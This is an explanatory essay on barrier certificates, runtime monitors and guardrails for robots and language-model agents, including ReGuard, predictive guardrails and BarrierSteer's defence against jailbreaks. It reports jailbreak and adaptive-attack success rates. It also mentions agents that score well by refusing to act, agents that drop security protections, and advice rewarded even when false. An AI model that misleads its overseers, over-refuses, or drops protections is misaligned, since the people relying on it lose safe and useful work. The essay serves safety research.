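The program divides the state space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. A linear function takes its lowest value on such a region at a corner, so checking the corners is enough. If the linear lower bound on the inequality is non-negative at every corner, the whole region passes. If the opposite bound reveals a violation, the program has found a counterexample. Otherwise it cuts the region across its longest edge and examines both halves. This is a form of branch-and-bound. It produces the smallest pieces where the inequality only just holds, and it may never finish where there is no margin.

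Vertovec and colleagues tested six systems, four with two state variables, one with three and one with four. For comparison, they gave the same networks to dReal, an SMT solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and mathematical conditions).

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Time with linear bounds | Regions examined | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
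| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | no result in time |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | no result in time |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | not applicable |

All six networks passed the check everywhere, and the checks ran on a computer with an ordinary gaming graphics card. Where both methods finished, linear bounds were more than 300 times faster than the other method. The comparison leaves out earlier verifiers built for ReLU networks because the six networks used smooth activation functions.

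Networks of the same size needed from 1,432 to three million regions, so the number depended far more on the system than on the network. Larger state spaces are therefore the main obstacle. Bhave and Khound trained a barrier for a quadrotor with 12 state variables but checked its inequalities only statistically.

Their work addresses another limitation: a proof for one arrangement of obstacles does not cover others. They describe the state relative to a single obstacle and prove that a barrier valid in those coordinates holds for every obstacle on every map, provided the coordinates contain enough information to predict how they will change. For example, an aircraft with a single upward thruster can brake with its engine when it approaches an obstacle from above, but from below it can slow down only by cutting thrust and letting gravity act. Coordinates that omit the direction to the obstacle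 do not distinguish these cases, so they fail the condition, and an aircraft with such a barrier hit obstacles in simulation. With several obstacles, the theorem also assumes that a single action can satisfy all their constraints at once.

### When failure can only be made unlikely

If random disturbances make failure possible from every state, a certificate can still bound its probability, as *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* sets out. For a system that moves in steps, the function B has to satisfy these conditions:

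- B(x) ≥ 0 everywhere;
- B(x) ≥ 1 in the failure set;
- outside the failure set, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than its present value.

The probability of ever failing is then at most the value of B at the starting state. If we stop the system when it fails, or after N steps if it hasn't failed by then, the average value of B at that moment is at most its starting value, because B never rises on average. B is at least 1 in the runs that failed and at least 0 in the others, so its average is also at least the probability of failing within N steps. This bound holds for every N, and therefore for all time.

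Suppose a machine fails when its safety margin m reaches zero. At each step the margin shrinks by one with probability 1/11 and grows by one with probability 10/11. Let B = 1/10ᵐ. If the machine starts at m = 2, B starts at 0.01. After one step B is 0.1 with probability 1/11 or 0.001 with probability 10/11, so its average is still 0.01. Since B is 1 at failure, the machine has at most a 1% chance of ever failing, however long it runs. An operator of 1,000 such machines should still be prepared for about ten failures.

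If the margin falls to 1, the bound rises to 10%. A safety filter could use the current value of B as a running bound on the risk and call the fallback policy when that value gets too high.

The guarantee depends on the probabilities in the model. If the margin actually shrinks with probability 1/5, the chance of failure from m = 2 is about 6%. The guarantee does not cover an adversary who can choose the disturbances. However, the bound holds for each starting state separately.

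Constant noise often makes the third condition impossible to satisfy. If B may rise by up to c per step on average, the same argument bounds the probability of failure within N steps by B + cN. With B = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the bound is 2% over 100 steps and 11% over 1,000. Vertovec and colleagues cite earlier work that used linear bounds to help check these conditions too.

### Checking the certificate during operation

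A proof made in advance covers many states that the system will never visit. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) propose a monitor that checks the certificate only where the system may soon go. At regular intervals, the monitor observes the state and computes a region containing every state the system could reach in the near future. A verifier then checks the barrier conditions throughout that region. If they fail anywhere, the monitor raises a warning and can trigger a fail-safe, such as an emergency stop.

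In a six-dimensional grid with 100 points per axis, a path as long as one side needs only 100 points, while the full grid needs 10¹². The exact path isn't known in advance, so the number of points the monitor actually needs lies somewhere in between.

The system keeps moving during each check. Let ε be the interval between observations and h the warning time that the fail-safe needs. A check may take up to ε, and its verdict must hold for another ε until the next one arrives, so the monitor looks 2ε + h ahead. Henzinger and colleagues prove that if every check finishes within ε, a positive verdict guarantees that the conditions hold along the system's actual path for at least the next h seconds.

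The car at 20 m/s needs 4 seconds to stop. With observations every 0.1 seconds, the monitor has to predict 4.2 seconds ahead. It has no access to the controller, so it must also allow for acceleration. If the car can accelerate at 2 m/s², the region it could reach extends 102 m down the road. A violation anywhere in that region raises the alarm, even if the car would never have gone there.

Henzinger and colleagues report little overhead in a satellite rendezvous case study. Their method assumes that the dynamics model is good enough to enclose every possible movement and that the verifier always finishes on time. It also assumes that the fail-safe works from whatever state the system is in when the warning comes, so the fail-safe needs its own backup set, checked beforehand. A proof before launch would have exposed the faulty certificate.

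### Certificates for unknown dynamics

Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, allow the certificate to rise temporarily and don't require the designer to know the full dynamics model.

For a system that moves in steps, the value of an ordinary barrier certificate must never rise. A k-inductive certificate may rise by up to ε at each step, as long as it is no higher after k steps than it was before them. It must be at most 0 where the system starts and above (k − 1)ε in the failure set. With k = 3 and ε = 0.1, for example, the certificate may take the values −0.05, 0.04, 0.12 and −0.06 at successive steps, and it must be above 0.2 in the failure set. It is at most 0 at steps 0, 3, 6 and so on, and it can rise by at most 0.1 at each of the two steps in between, so it never exceeds 0.2 and the system never reaches the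 failure set.

Wooding and colleagues obtained the dynamics by starting from a dictionary of terms that might appear in the equations, such as x₁, e^(−x₁) and sin²(x₁). They then recorded the system's movement and solved for the coefficients. With six terms, one recorded path of seven states was enough. An SMT solver checked the certificate against the resulting equations.

The network in this example had four hidden neurons and was trained on 1,000 states of a system with two state variables. The solver found a counterexample, and the network passed the check after one round of retraining with 20 states near it. A simpler system, with k = 3, took seven rounds.

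The certificate from the first example satisfies the relaxed conditions but fails the ordinary ones. Some other function might still satisfy the ordinary conditions, though Wooding and colleagues take the failure as evidence that only the relaxed ones could have produced a valid solution. They also report, as a general observation, that the relaxed certificates took fewer rounds to find.

The method requires more prior knowledge of the system than the word "unknown" in the title suggests. The dictionary must contain every term that appears in the true equations, and the recorded data must be free of noise. If the dictionary for a falling object has no term for air resistance, the calculation can still return coefficients that fit a short recording. The solver's safety proof will then apply to an object falling through a vacuum rather than to the real one. Wooding and colleagues point to existing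 methods that could extend the approach to noisy data or to missing terms with known limits.

### Language models that propose barriers

Finding a good form for a barrier takes experience, so Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) gave the task to language models in *BarrierBench*. The benchmark has 100 systems with one to eight state variables. In 68 of them, the model must also design a controller.

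The procedure resembles the training loop for neural networks. The language model receives the equations, the starting states and the failure set, along with a solved example of a similar system if the database has one. It proposes a formula, which the program tests at 5,000 sampled states. If the formula passes, an SMT solver looks for a counterexample among all states. The model receives any violation and revises its proposal.

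| Model | Solved with a single prompt | Solved with examples and solver feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 of 100 | 46 of 100 |

Both models are old, so the gain from feedback is more informative than the totals. Of Claude's 90 solutions, 49 came on the first attempt.

One of the solutions is short enough to check by hand. The system has four state variables:

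ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 4.5, ẋ₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 3, ẋ₃ = −0.5x₃, ẋ₄ = −0.3x₄.

The proposed barrier is B = (x₁ − 4.5)² + (x₂ − 1.5)² + x₃² + x₄² − 25. If a = x₁ − 4.5 and b = x₂ − 1.5, then a² + b² changes at the rate −a² − b² − (a − b)², which is never positive. x₃² and x₄² shrink as well, so B never rises. B is below −14 at every starting state and above 51 in the failure set, which proves that the system is safe.

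Some of the systems are much easier than the braking car. In one, the state shrinks a hundredfold in a single step. In another, four separate controls act directly on the four state variables, with no limit on their strength. Such controls can always pull the system back in time, so every state outside the failure set is recoverable, whereas the braking car has unrecoverable states because its brakes are limited.

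The language model doesn't need to be trustworthy, since a wrong proposal does no harm if the solver rejects it, but the translation of the problem for the solver does need to be. In this framework a language model also chooses the solver, and it may replace functions that the solver can't handle with Taylor approximations, which are polynomials that closely match a function near one point. Unless the check also bounds the approximation error, as Vertovec and colleagues do, the solver proves the safety of a slightly different system.

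## A recovery guardrail for language-model agents

A solver can check a barrier only against a dynamics model written as equations, and an agent that shops on a website has no such model. The agent reads the page as text and answers in text, which another program turns into a click. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a safety filter for such agents with the learned safety values that robots use.

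A guardrail is a component that checks a language model's inputs or outputs. Most guardrails classify text and refuse whatever looks unsafe. ReGuard predicts whether a proposed action would make a failure unavoidable and, if so, replaces that action with a different one. The work first appeared in October 2025, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI published it in its conference proceedings in July 2026.

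### Text as the state

The agent never sees the true state of the world, only a record of what it has read and written, so Pandya and colleagues use an encoding of that record as the state. The record can be as long as the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once. The viability kernel is then the set of encoded records from which some way of answering keeps the world out of the failure set forever.

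The failure set still consists of outcomes in the world, such as collisions or overspent budgets, rather than forbidden sentences, because "steer left" may be harmless or fatal depending on where the obstacle is.

In the experiments, the prompts describe only the present scene. That is enough for a car moving at constant speed, since its position, heading and surroundings determine what can happen next. An agent that manages a company's files also needs a record of earlier commands, because one from hours ago may have deleted the only backup.

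### From token scores to safety values

ReGuard is a version of Meta's open model Llama 3.2 with about one billion parameters. Like other language models, it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a score, called a logit, for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. A higher score makes a token more likely.

Training turns each token's score into the safety value Q of choosing that token, so the same network can serve as both the monitor and the fallback policy.

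Suppose the possible answers are A (steer right), B (straight on) and C (steer left), with scores of −0.4, −1.1 and 0.6. If the main agent answers B, the monitor predicts a failure because B's score is negative, and the fallback policy answers C instead. The sign of an ordinary logit has no such meaning, because adding 2 to every logit would leave the probabilities of all tokens unchanged. Adding 2 to these scores would turn B's −1.1 into 0.9, and the monitor would let the agent drive straight on.

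A model that could choose any token to maximise safety would soon produce gibberish. The usual remedy penalises the model for departing from its original outputs, but this penalty can interfere with learning the correct sign. ReGuard instead chooses only from the original model's most likely tokens, taking the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. This set may exclude every safe token. If the original model gives A a probability of 92%, ReGuard must choose A, even if only C is safe.

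An answer can contain many tokens, but the world changes only once the answer is complete. The last token therefore receives the margin to failure that results from the answer, while earlier tokens receive the margin from before it. The discount factor of 0.99 also applies only to the last token. If it applied to every token, the consequences of a 50-token answer would count for about 60% of their full weight, and wordy advice would get a different value from brief advice with the same effect.

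### Driving by multiple choice

In the main test, a simulated car moves at 10 m/s and cannot slow down. Every half second, the agent chooses to turn right, go straight or turn left, with a turning radius of 12 m. The car must reach the far end of a 60 m wide track without leaving it or hitting either of two round obstacles.

For comparison, Pandya and colleagues trained a filter that receives the car's exact position and heading as numbers, and its performance approximates the best possible. They also tested five larger language models with no training for the task, and two small ones trained to imitate a judge or win its approval. Each system in the table drove the car by itself.

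| System | Reached the goal | Failed | Safe actions passed | Unsafe actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% | 100% | 100% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% | 99% | 56% |
| Small model trained to copy the true-state filter | 81.9% | 16.2% | not measured | not measured |
| Small model trained on another model's judgement | 44.4% | 55.6% | not measured | not measured |
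| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% | 2% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% | 25% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8% | 76.8% | 95% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 22.3% | 72.5% | 52% | 58% |

As monitors, GPT-5 rejected almost every action and Llama 70B accepted almost every action, so neither distinguished safe actions from unsafe ones. GPT-4o's figures are strange because, if taken literally, they mean that reversing all its answers would produce a nearly perfect monitor.

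ReGuard did much better than models many times its size because its training included the consequences of its actions. But it was trained and tested on the same track, with the obstacles in the same two places, so the results do not show how it would drive on another track. The larger models are also all old now.

Some runs may have started from positions where no controller could avoid a failure. With the true-state filter, 13.2% of runs failed, so at most 13.2% started from such positions. If ReGuard's runs started from the same positions, at least three in ten of its failures were avoidable.

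### Why unsafe actions passed as safe

The 56% figure is the monitor's true-negative rate, the share of unsafe actions it flagged. It passed the other 44% as safe. An action counted as unsafe if the car failed even though ReGuard's fallback policy took over right after it.

Yet ReGuard's classification of which states were still recoverable matched the true-state filter's almost perfectly. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.99 out of 1. Pandya and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the monitor overestimating what the fallback policy can do. In the terms used for the braking car, the monitor has learned roughly where the viability kernel ends, but ReGuard's fallback policy is safe only in a smaller backup set.

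Suppose that car is travelling at 20 m/s, and a monitor correctly places the edge of the kernel 40 m from the wall. If the monitor hands over there to a driver who brakes at half strength and needs 80 m to stop, it intervenes 40 m too late, even though a driver braking at full strength could still have stopped.

In the driving test, ReGuard switched at a value of zero, which left no margin for error. A calibrated threshold, like those used for learned robot filters, would make the monitor intervene earlier.

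### Refusal is also an action

When a conventional guardrail detects danger, it blocks the agent's output and the agent does nothing. Pandya and colleagues argue that this can itself cause harm, since a car heading for an obstacle will hit it if the agent doesn't steer. Doing nothing is always safe only if it keeps the system inside the viability kernel from every state in which the guardrail might intervene. This condition holds for an agent sending e-mail but not for one driving a car.

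They tested this with a guardrail modelled on Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, which they retrained for driving. Its only response to danger was to stop the simulation. It had the lowest failure rate of all the guardrails, but they call this cheating, because a real car would have kept moving. Runs with this guardrail reached the goal no more often than runs without one.

Blocking an agent's action on a computer often works because nothing changes while the agent chooses another. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a desktop, blocks an unsafe click and returns an explanation, and the agent then proposes another action from the same state. This procedure is unsafe if a backup is about to expire or a scheduled payment is about to go out.

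*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) points out that withholding information can also be dangerous, because a refusal may keep people from recognising a danger or finding a remedy. The paper proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a guardrail that is a computer program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. Some policies have no such algorithm, so any such guardrail for them must block some permitted outputs or pass some forbidden ones.

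But taking over from the agent is also risky, since a fallback policy must be able to act and can act wrongly. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes agents that get a task working again after a security service fails, but drop the protections that the service provided. It proposes ARGUS, which carries the security requirements over to the new plan and checks them again before any sensitive step takes effect. For a viability filter, this means including the loss of a protection in the failure set. Otherwise the fallback policy may give up that protection to avoid some other failure.

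*LEANGUARD* (2026) changes less of the agent's proposal. When a policy blocks a command, the system searches for an edit that preserves the user's intent, then proves that the edited command complies with the policy. The proof covers only that command, so a series of permitted commands could still end in failure if the policy does not rule out the combination.

The argument against refusal is convincing when the environment keeps changing even if the agent does nothing. If nothing happens until the agent acts, refusing is still better, because it requires no prediction, and ReGuard's predictions missed 44% of the unsafe actions.

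### A warning one step ahead comes too late

The retrained Llama Guard learned from 200,000 examples, each labelled by whether the next step caused a failure. To test whether it lacked only a way to recover, Pandya and colleagues combined it with the small models from the driving test. One of these models reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove for the whole run, but using it as the fallback policy did not substantially improve Llama Guard's results.

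The reason is the car's turning radius. A car heading straight for the edge of the track travels another 12 m towards it before running parallel, even when turning as sharply as it can. From 15 m away it can turn in time, but after another half second straight on it is 10 m away and certain to leave the track. A monitor that checks only the next 5 m approves this step. It first warns when the car is about 5 m from the edge, a second after the last chance to turn.

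*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) likewise argues that guardrails assessing text one step at a time may detect an unsafe outcome only once the model is committed to it.

ReGuard learns values that account for outcomes further ahead, and it trains the monitor and the fallback policy together. It was tested as a filter for three Llama agents with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and it produced a higher share of successful runs than any other guardrail tested. The same trained guardrail was used for all three agents, without access to their internal workings.

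### A shopping cart with five clicks left

The second test takes place on a simulated shopping site. A cart exceeds the user's $50 budget, and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. One starting cart contains seven items, priced at $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99.

This problem is small enough to solve by hand. The state is the items in the cart and the number of removals left, and failure means checking out above $50. The table shows what Llama 3.1 8B did without a guardrail. The last column assumes the agent makes the best use of its remaining removals.

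| Item removed | Cart total afterwards | Lowest total still possible at checkout |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | $469.89 | $31.46 |
| $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 |
| $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 |
| $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 |
| $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 |
| $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 |

The third removal was the irreversible action. Before it, the agent could have finished with $18.54 to spare, but afterwards even the best choices would have left it 99 cents over budget. The cart total fell with every click, so a monitor that tracked only the total would have shown steady progress. From the same start, ReGuard and GPT-4o both finished at $40.94.

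This test doesn't quite fit the formal definition of safety, which requires the system never to enter the failure set. Pandya and colleagues define the margin to failure as the budget minus the cart total, and this margin is negative before the agent has done anything. The reported success rate is based only on the final total.

ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of the eight starting carts (87.5%), while the untrained Llama models succeeded from four or five (50% to 62.5%). With so few carts, the 95% confidence interval for a success rate of seven in eight is wide, from 47% to almost 100%. Still, GPT-4o's result suggests that a guardrail needs no special training for some familiar tasks.

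### Advice to a simulated driver

In the third test, ReGuard can advise the driver in words but cannot steer the car. The driver is Llama 3.1 8B, in two versions. One has no special instructions, and the other follows advice only if it sounds urgent and otherwise does something different from what was advised. ReGuard's prompt includes the correct steering choice, taken from the true-state filter, so this part of the test measures its ability to persuade the driver rather than its ability to find a safe action.

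| Advice | Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step, from the untrained 1B model | ordinary | 82.4% | 16.6% |
| At every step, from ReGuard | ordinary | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| At every step, from the untrained 1B model | needs urgency | 42.9% | 56.7% |
| At every step, from ReGuard | needs urgency | 53.3% | 46.5% |
| None | ordinary | 44.9% | 54.7% |
| Only when the monitor intervenes, from ReGuard | ordinary | 64.2% | 25.4% |
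| None | needs urgency | 26.4% | 67.8% |
| Only when the monitor intervenes, from ReGuard | needs urgency | 41.6% | 57.1% |

The untrained model also received the correct answer, so the first four rows show the effect of training. This effect was small for the ordinary driver and larger for the driver who needed urgency. ReGuard warned the second driver about dangerous obstacles and put the direction in capital letters. The gains in the last four rows also include the benefit of knowing the correct answer, which the driver acting alone did not have. ReGuard intervened in 62% of steps with the ordinary driver and 72% with the driver who needed urgency.

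This kind of training rewards advice for its effect on the driver, whether or not the advice is true. A false alarm that prevented a collision would score as well as accurate advice, unless the designer included misleading the driver in the failure set.

### What the learned safe set guarantees

The definition of the safe set requires the system to avoid failure at all times, but the equation for computing it takes the average value of the possible next states, which is a weaker requirement when outcomes are uncertain.

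Suppose a shopping agent with a $50 budget is about to buy an item for $30, and the site reveals the delivery charge only after the purchase. The charge is $10 with probability 90% and $25 with probability 10%, so the final margin is either $10 or −$5. The average margin is $8.50, so the equation classifies the purchase as safe, even though it has a 10% chance of exceeding the budget. A worst-case kernel would exclude the purchase because the higher charge would put the agent over budget.

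The average does not limit the probability of failure either. If both charges were equally likely, the average would be $2.50, and the purchase would count as safe despite a 50% chance of failure. If the charge were $10 with probability 99% and $1,070 with probability 1%, the average would be −$0.60, and the equation would reject a purchase that has a 99% chance of staying within budget.

Barrier certificates for random systems also use averages, but the limits on their values turn an average into a bound on the probability of failure. The safety value has no such limits, so a large margin in good outcomes can offset any number of bad ones in the average.

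The driving test could not expose this weakness because the simulated car always responds to steering the same way, so there is only one possible next state and the average equals the worst case. Pandya and colleagues note that if a text could describe several real states, the definition would have to require all of them to be safe, but they do not use this version in their calculations.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses such a worst-case rule for filters that rely on learned world models. The filter compares the encoded state the model predicted with the one inferred from the next observation. It uses these prediction errors to build a set of plausible states, then uses the lowest safety value in the set. In the delivery-charge example, this rule would reject the purchase if the set included the $25 charge.

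ReGuard's training rewards reaching a goal while avoiding failure, so the learned set is closer to a capture basin with the goal as its target than to a viability kernel. A car that circles forever on a clear stretch of track belongs to the viability kernel, but it never reaches the goal.

### The need for a simulator and a fixed failure set

Pandya and colleagues note that their method needs a simulator that reliably reports whether an action led to harm, and that many kinds of agent work have none. A simulated car can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone. A simulator for an agent that manages a company's data would need to model which backups survive a deletion, and at PocketOS even the hosting company's staff had trouble establishing that.

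Each guardrail is also trained for one fixed failure set, but different users may want different failure sets. *AnySafe*, by Agrawal and colleagues and cited by Tabbara and colleagues, adapts a robot's filter to a new constraint while the robot runs. The language-conditioned filter for robot arms takes the constraint in words, but its collision rates show that it doesn't always enforce the constraint it is given.

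### Guardrails that predict without training on outcomes

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a simulator by using a general language model to predict the consequences of an agent's actions. The model describes the short-term and long-term effects of each proposed action and compares them with written safety rules. If every option looks too risky, the agent gets an explanation and revises its plan. The paper gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to get a project running. The change breaks other programs that depend on the old version, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the system.

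They report a safety rate above 97.6% on two benchmarks. However, one consisted entirely of attacks they classify as short-term risks, so it did not test the long-term predictions.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails of this type with newer models. In one setting, the guardrail checked each eligible action and blocked those it predicted to be unsafe. The first two pairs of columns below are scores out of 100 for office-type work, and the last pair is the share of household tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

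| Agent | Rule-keeping, no guardrail | With guardrail | Task completion, no guardrail | With guardrail | Safe household tasks, no guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

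The guardrail helped all four agents follow the rules better in office work, but it helped only one in the household. With it, the models processed about six times as much text in office work and three times as much in the household. In separate tests on recorded runs, several models missed many more of the distant risks than the near ones.

Even the improvement in rule-keeping may have little to do with good predictions. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the guardrail's predictions for Qwen with irrelevant text, the model's rule-keeping score rose to 88.6 while task completion fell to 71.9. With inverted predictions, rule-keeping reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, so it can score well on this measure by refusing to act.

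Zhao and colleagues also replaced the predictions with actual results by running each proposed action in a sandbox first. The rule-keeping score was then 84.7, about the same as with the ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs. They conclude that the agent did not carry the evidence over into its later decisions. Another possible cause is that the sandbox shows whether the next state is a failure but not whether the agent can still avoid failure from there.

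## Barrier functions inside a language model

ReGuard checks an agent's answer and replaces it if necessary. A barrier can also act earlier, on the numbers a language model computes while it writes. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) built such a control barrier function, called BarrierSteer. They measured large drops in harmful answers and proved a theorem about these numbers, but the theorem does not cover what happens when the model's text is a command.

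### A safe region learned from labelled answers

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that summarises the text so far. In Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest model tested, the list has 1,536 numbers. BarrierSteer uses the hidden state at layer 20 as its state h. The later layers turn h into probabilities for the next token.

To identify unsafe hidden states, Tran and colleagues gave each model 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, using nine attack methods. A separate language model labelled each complete answer as safe or unsafe, and the researchers applied that label to the hidden state of every token in the answer. This produced about 2.75 million labelled states per model.

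The first words of a harmful answer are usually harmless, but their hidden states are still labelled unsafe because the answer later became harmful. The labels therefore roughly predict where the model's own continuation leads. They do not show whether some other continuation would have stayed harmless, which determines whether a state belongs to the viability kernel. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) instead applies reachability analysis to hidden states to detect unsafe trajectories early.

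BarrierSteer has four barriers, b₁ to b₄, each a small neural network that turns a hidden state into one number. Training adds up two kinds of penalty:

- at a safe state, max(0, −bₖ(h)) for each barrier, which is zero only if all four are non-negative;
- at an unsafe state, max(0, minₖ bₖ(h) + ε), which is zero only if at least one barrier is at −ε or below.

The learned safe set consists of the states where all four barriers are non-negative.

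### The smallest change to the hidden state

Let hₜ be the hidden state for the newest token. The model's own movement since the previous token is u₀ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁. If a barrier b is negative at hₜ, BarrierSteer looks for the movement u that is closest to u₀ and satisfies the barrier inequality:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇b(hₜ)·u + αb(hₜ) ≥ 0.

The gradient ∇b points in the direction in which b rises fastest. For a linear barrier, b(h) = w·h + c, the gradient is w everywhere, and the solution is

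u* = u₀ + max(0, −(w·u₀ + αb(hₜ))) w/‖w‖².

If u₀ already satisfies the inequality, the maximum is zero and u₀ stays the same. Otherwise, the nearest acceptable movement lies on the boundary of the permitted region. The shortest path from u₀ to the boundary is perpendicular to it, along w, so the formula shifts u₀ in that direction just far enough to reach the boundary. The model then continues from the new state h′ = hₜ₋₁ + u*. For a curved barrier, the formula uses the gradient at hₜ.

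Suppose the hidden state h consists of two numbers, x and y, with b(h) = 3x + 4y − 12 and α = 0.1. The state moves from (2, 2), where b = 2, to (1, 1), where b = −5. Then w·u₀ is −7 and αb is −0.5, so the correction is 7.5 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.9, 1.2). The corrected state is (1.9, 2.2), where b = 2.5.

If b had been −6 at the previous token, the move to −5 would have satisfied the inequality without correction, even though the state would still have been unsafe. The inequality requires only that a violation shrink by a certain fraction.

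A larger α delayed the intervention for the braking car, but it makes BarrierSteer's intervention stronger, because BarrierSteer acts only after the state has left the safe set, where b is negative.

To handle several barriers at once, BarrierSteer merges them into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁(h)) + … + e^(−κb_K(h))).

B is always below the smallest of the K barriers, so a state with B ≥ 0 satisfies every constraint. The gap is at most (ln K)/κ, which is about 0.014 for four barriers and κ = 100, the value in the main tests.

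### Attack rates, lost ability and delay

Tran and colleagues tested four open models, all released in 2023 or 2024, on 80 harmful requests held out of training. They used the same nine attack methods as in training, including automated prompt searches, jailbreaks written by people, persuasion and plain requests. They also used a tenth, adaptive attack that was not in training and optimised its prompts against the defended model. Each cell gives the result without BarrierSteer, then with it.

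| Model | Nine attacks, success rate | Adaptive attack, success rate | Harmless prompts refused | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 71.9% → 71.9% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.7% → 63.1% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 46.5% → 46.6% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
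| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 55.7% → 55.7% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The protection against familiar attacks is impressive, but it varies between training runs. Ministral's average attack success rate and its spread over five runs are possible only if all the successful attacks occurred in one run, where about 4% of attacks succeeded. One automated method succeeded 32.5% of the time in that run.

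The results also depend on α. Tran and colleagues say they used α = 0.01, but their figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match the appendix results for α = 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded against Ministral 61% of the time and against Gemma 73%, slightly more often than with no defence. At 0.1, Qwen refused 60% of harmless prompts. Neither value produces all the figures in the table, so an operator would have to tune α for each model.

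Qwen's mathematics score fell by about half. The score was just as low at α = 0.001, and three other methods that alter hidden states reduced it by a similar amount, so the cause may be something the methods share rather than the strength of the steering.

Corrections add little delay. A correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per token, and Qwen took 39.4 seconds to produce a full set of answers instead of 35.3, an increase of 12%. An earlier method, which enforces linear constraints by searching at each step, took 102 seconds.

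The barriers' computed direction for the change matters, as well as their use in deciding when to intervene. When Tran and colleagues used the barriers on Gemma only to decide when to apply a fixed change, attacks still succeeded 18.2% or 12.5% of the time, depending on the change.

They also trained 14 barriers for separate categories of harm, such as fraud and violence. Without a barrier, 22.8% of Qwen's answers were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together to 0.9%. But this test used α = 1, at which Qwen had refused 77% of harmless prompts in the main experiments. It also used κ = 0.01, which allows the merged barrier to lie up to 264 below the smallest of the 14. Unless the separate barriers produce values in the hundreds, the merged one is negative nearly everywhere and requires very large corrections. Some of the improvement may therefore come from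 stronger steering rather than better coverage. The results reported for this test include no measure of usefulness, so the low rate of harmful answers could also reflect nonsensical output.

### Filtering the next token

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, had already proposed a barrier that works on the text itself. In their 2025 version, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, the state x is the text so far, and the failure set contains every text that an existing sentiment classifier does not label "positive". The barrier h(x) is the classifier's score for "positive" minus the higher of its scores for "neutral" and "negative".

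Before the model adds a token t, the filter checks whether

h(x ⊕ t) ≥ γh(x),

where x ⊕ t is the text with t added and γ lies between 0 and 1. It removes the tokens that fail and rescales the probabilities of the others. Suppose h(x) is 0.5 and γ is 0.4, so the text must keep a score of at least 0.2. Three possible tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and would lead to scores of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The filter removes the second, even though the text would still be positive, and the other two now have probabilities of 71% and 29%. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that this is the smallest possible change that excludes the forbidden tokens, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

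The proof assumes that at least one token passes the filter. With γ = 1, which never lets the score fall, the filter rejected about 10,500 tokens per text, and each text was at most 30 tokens long.

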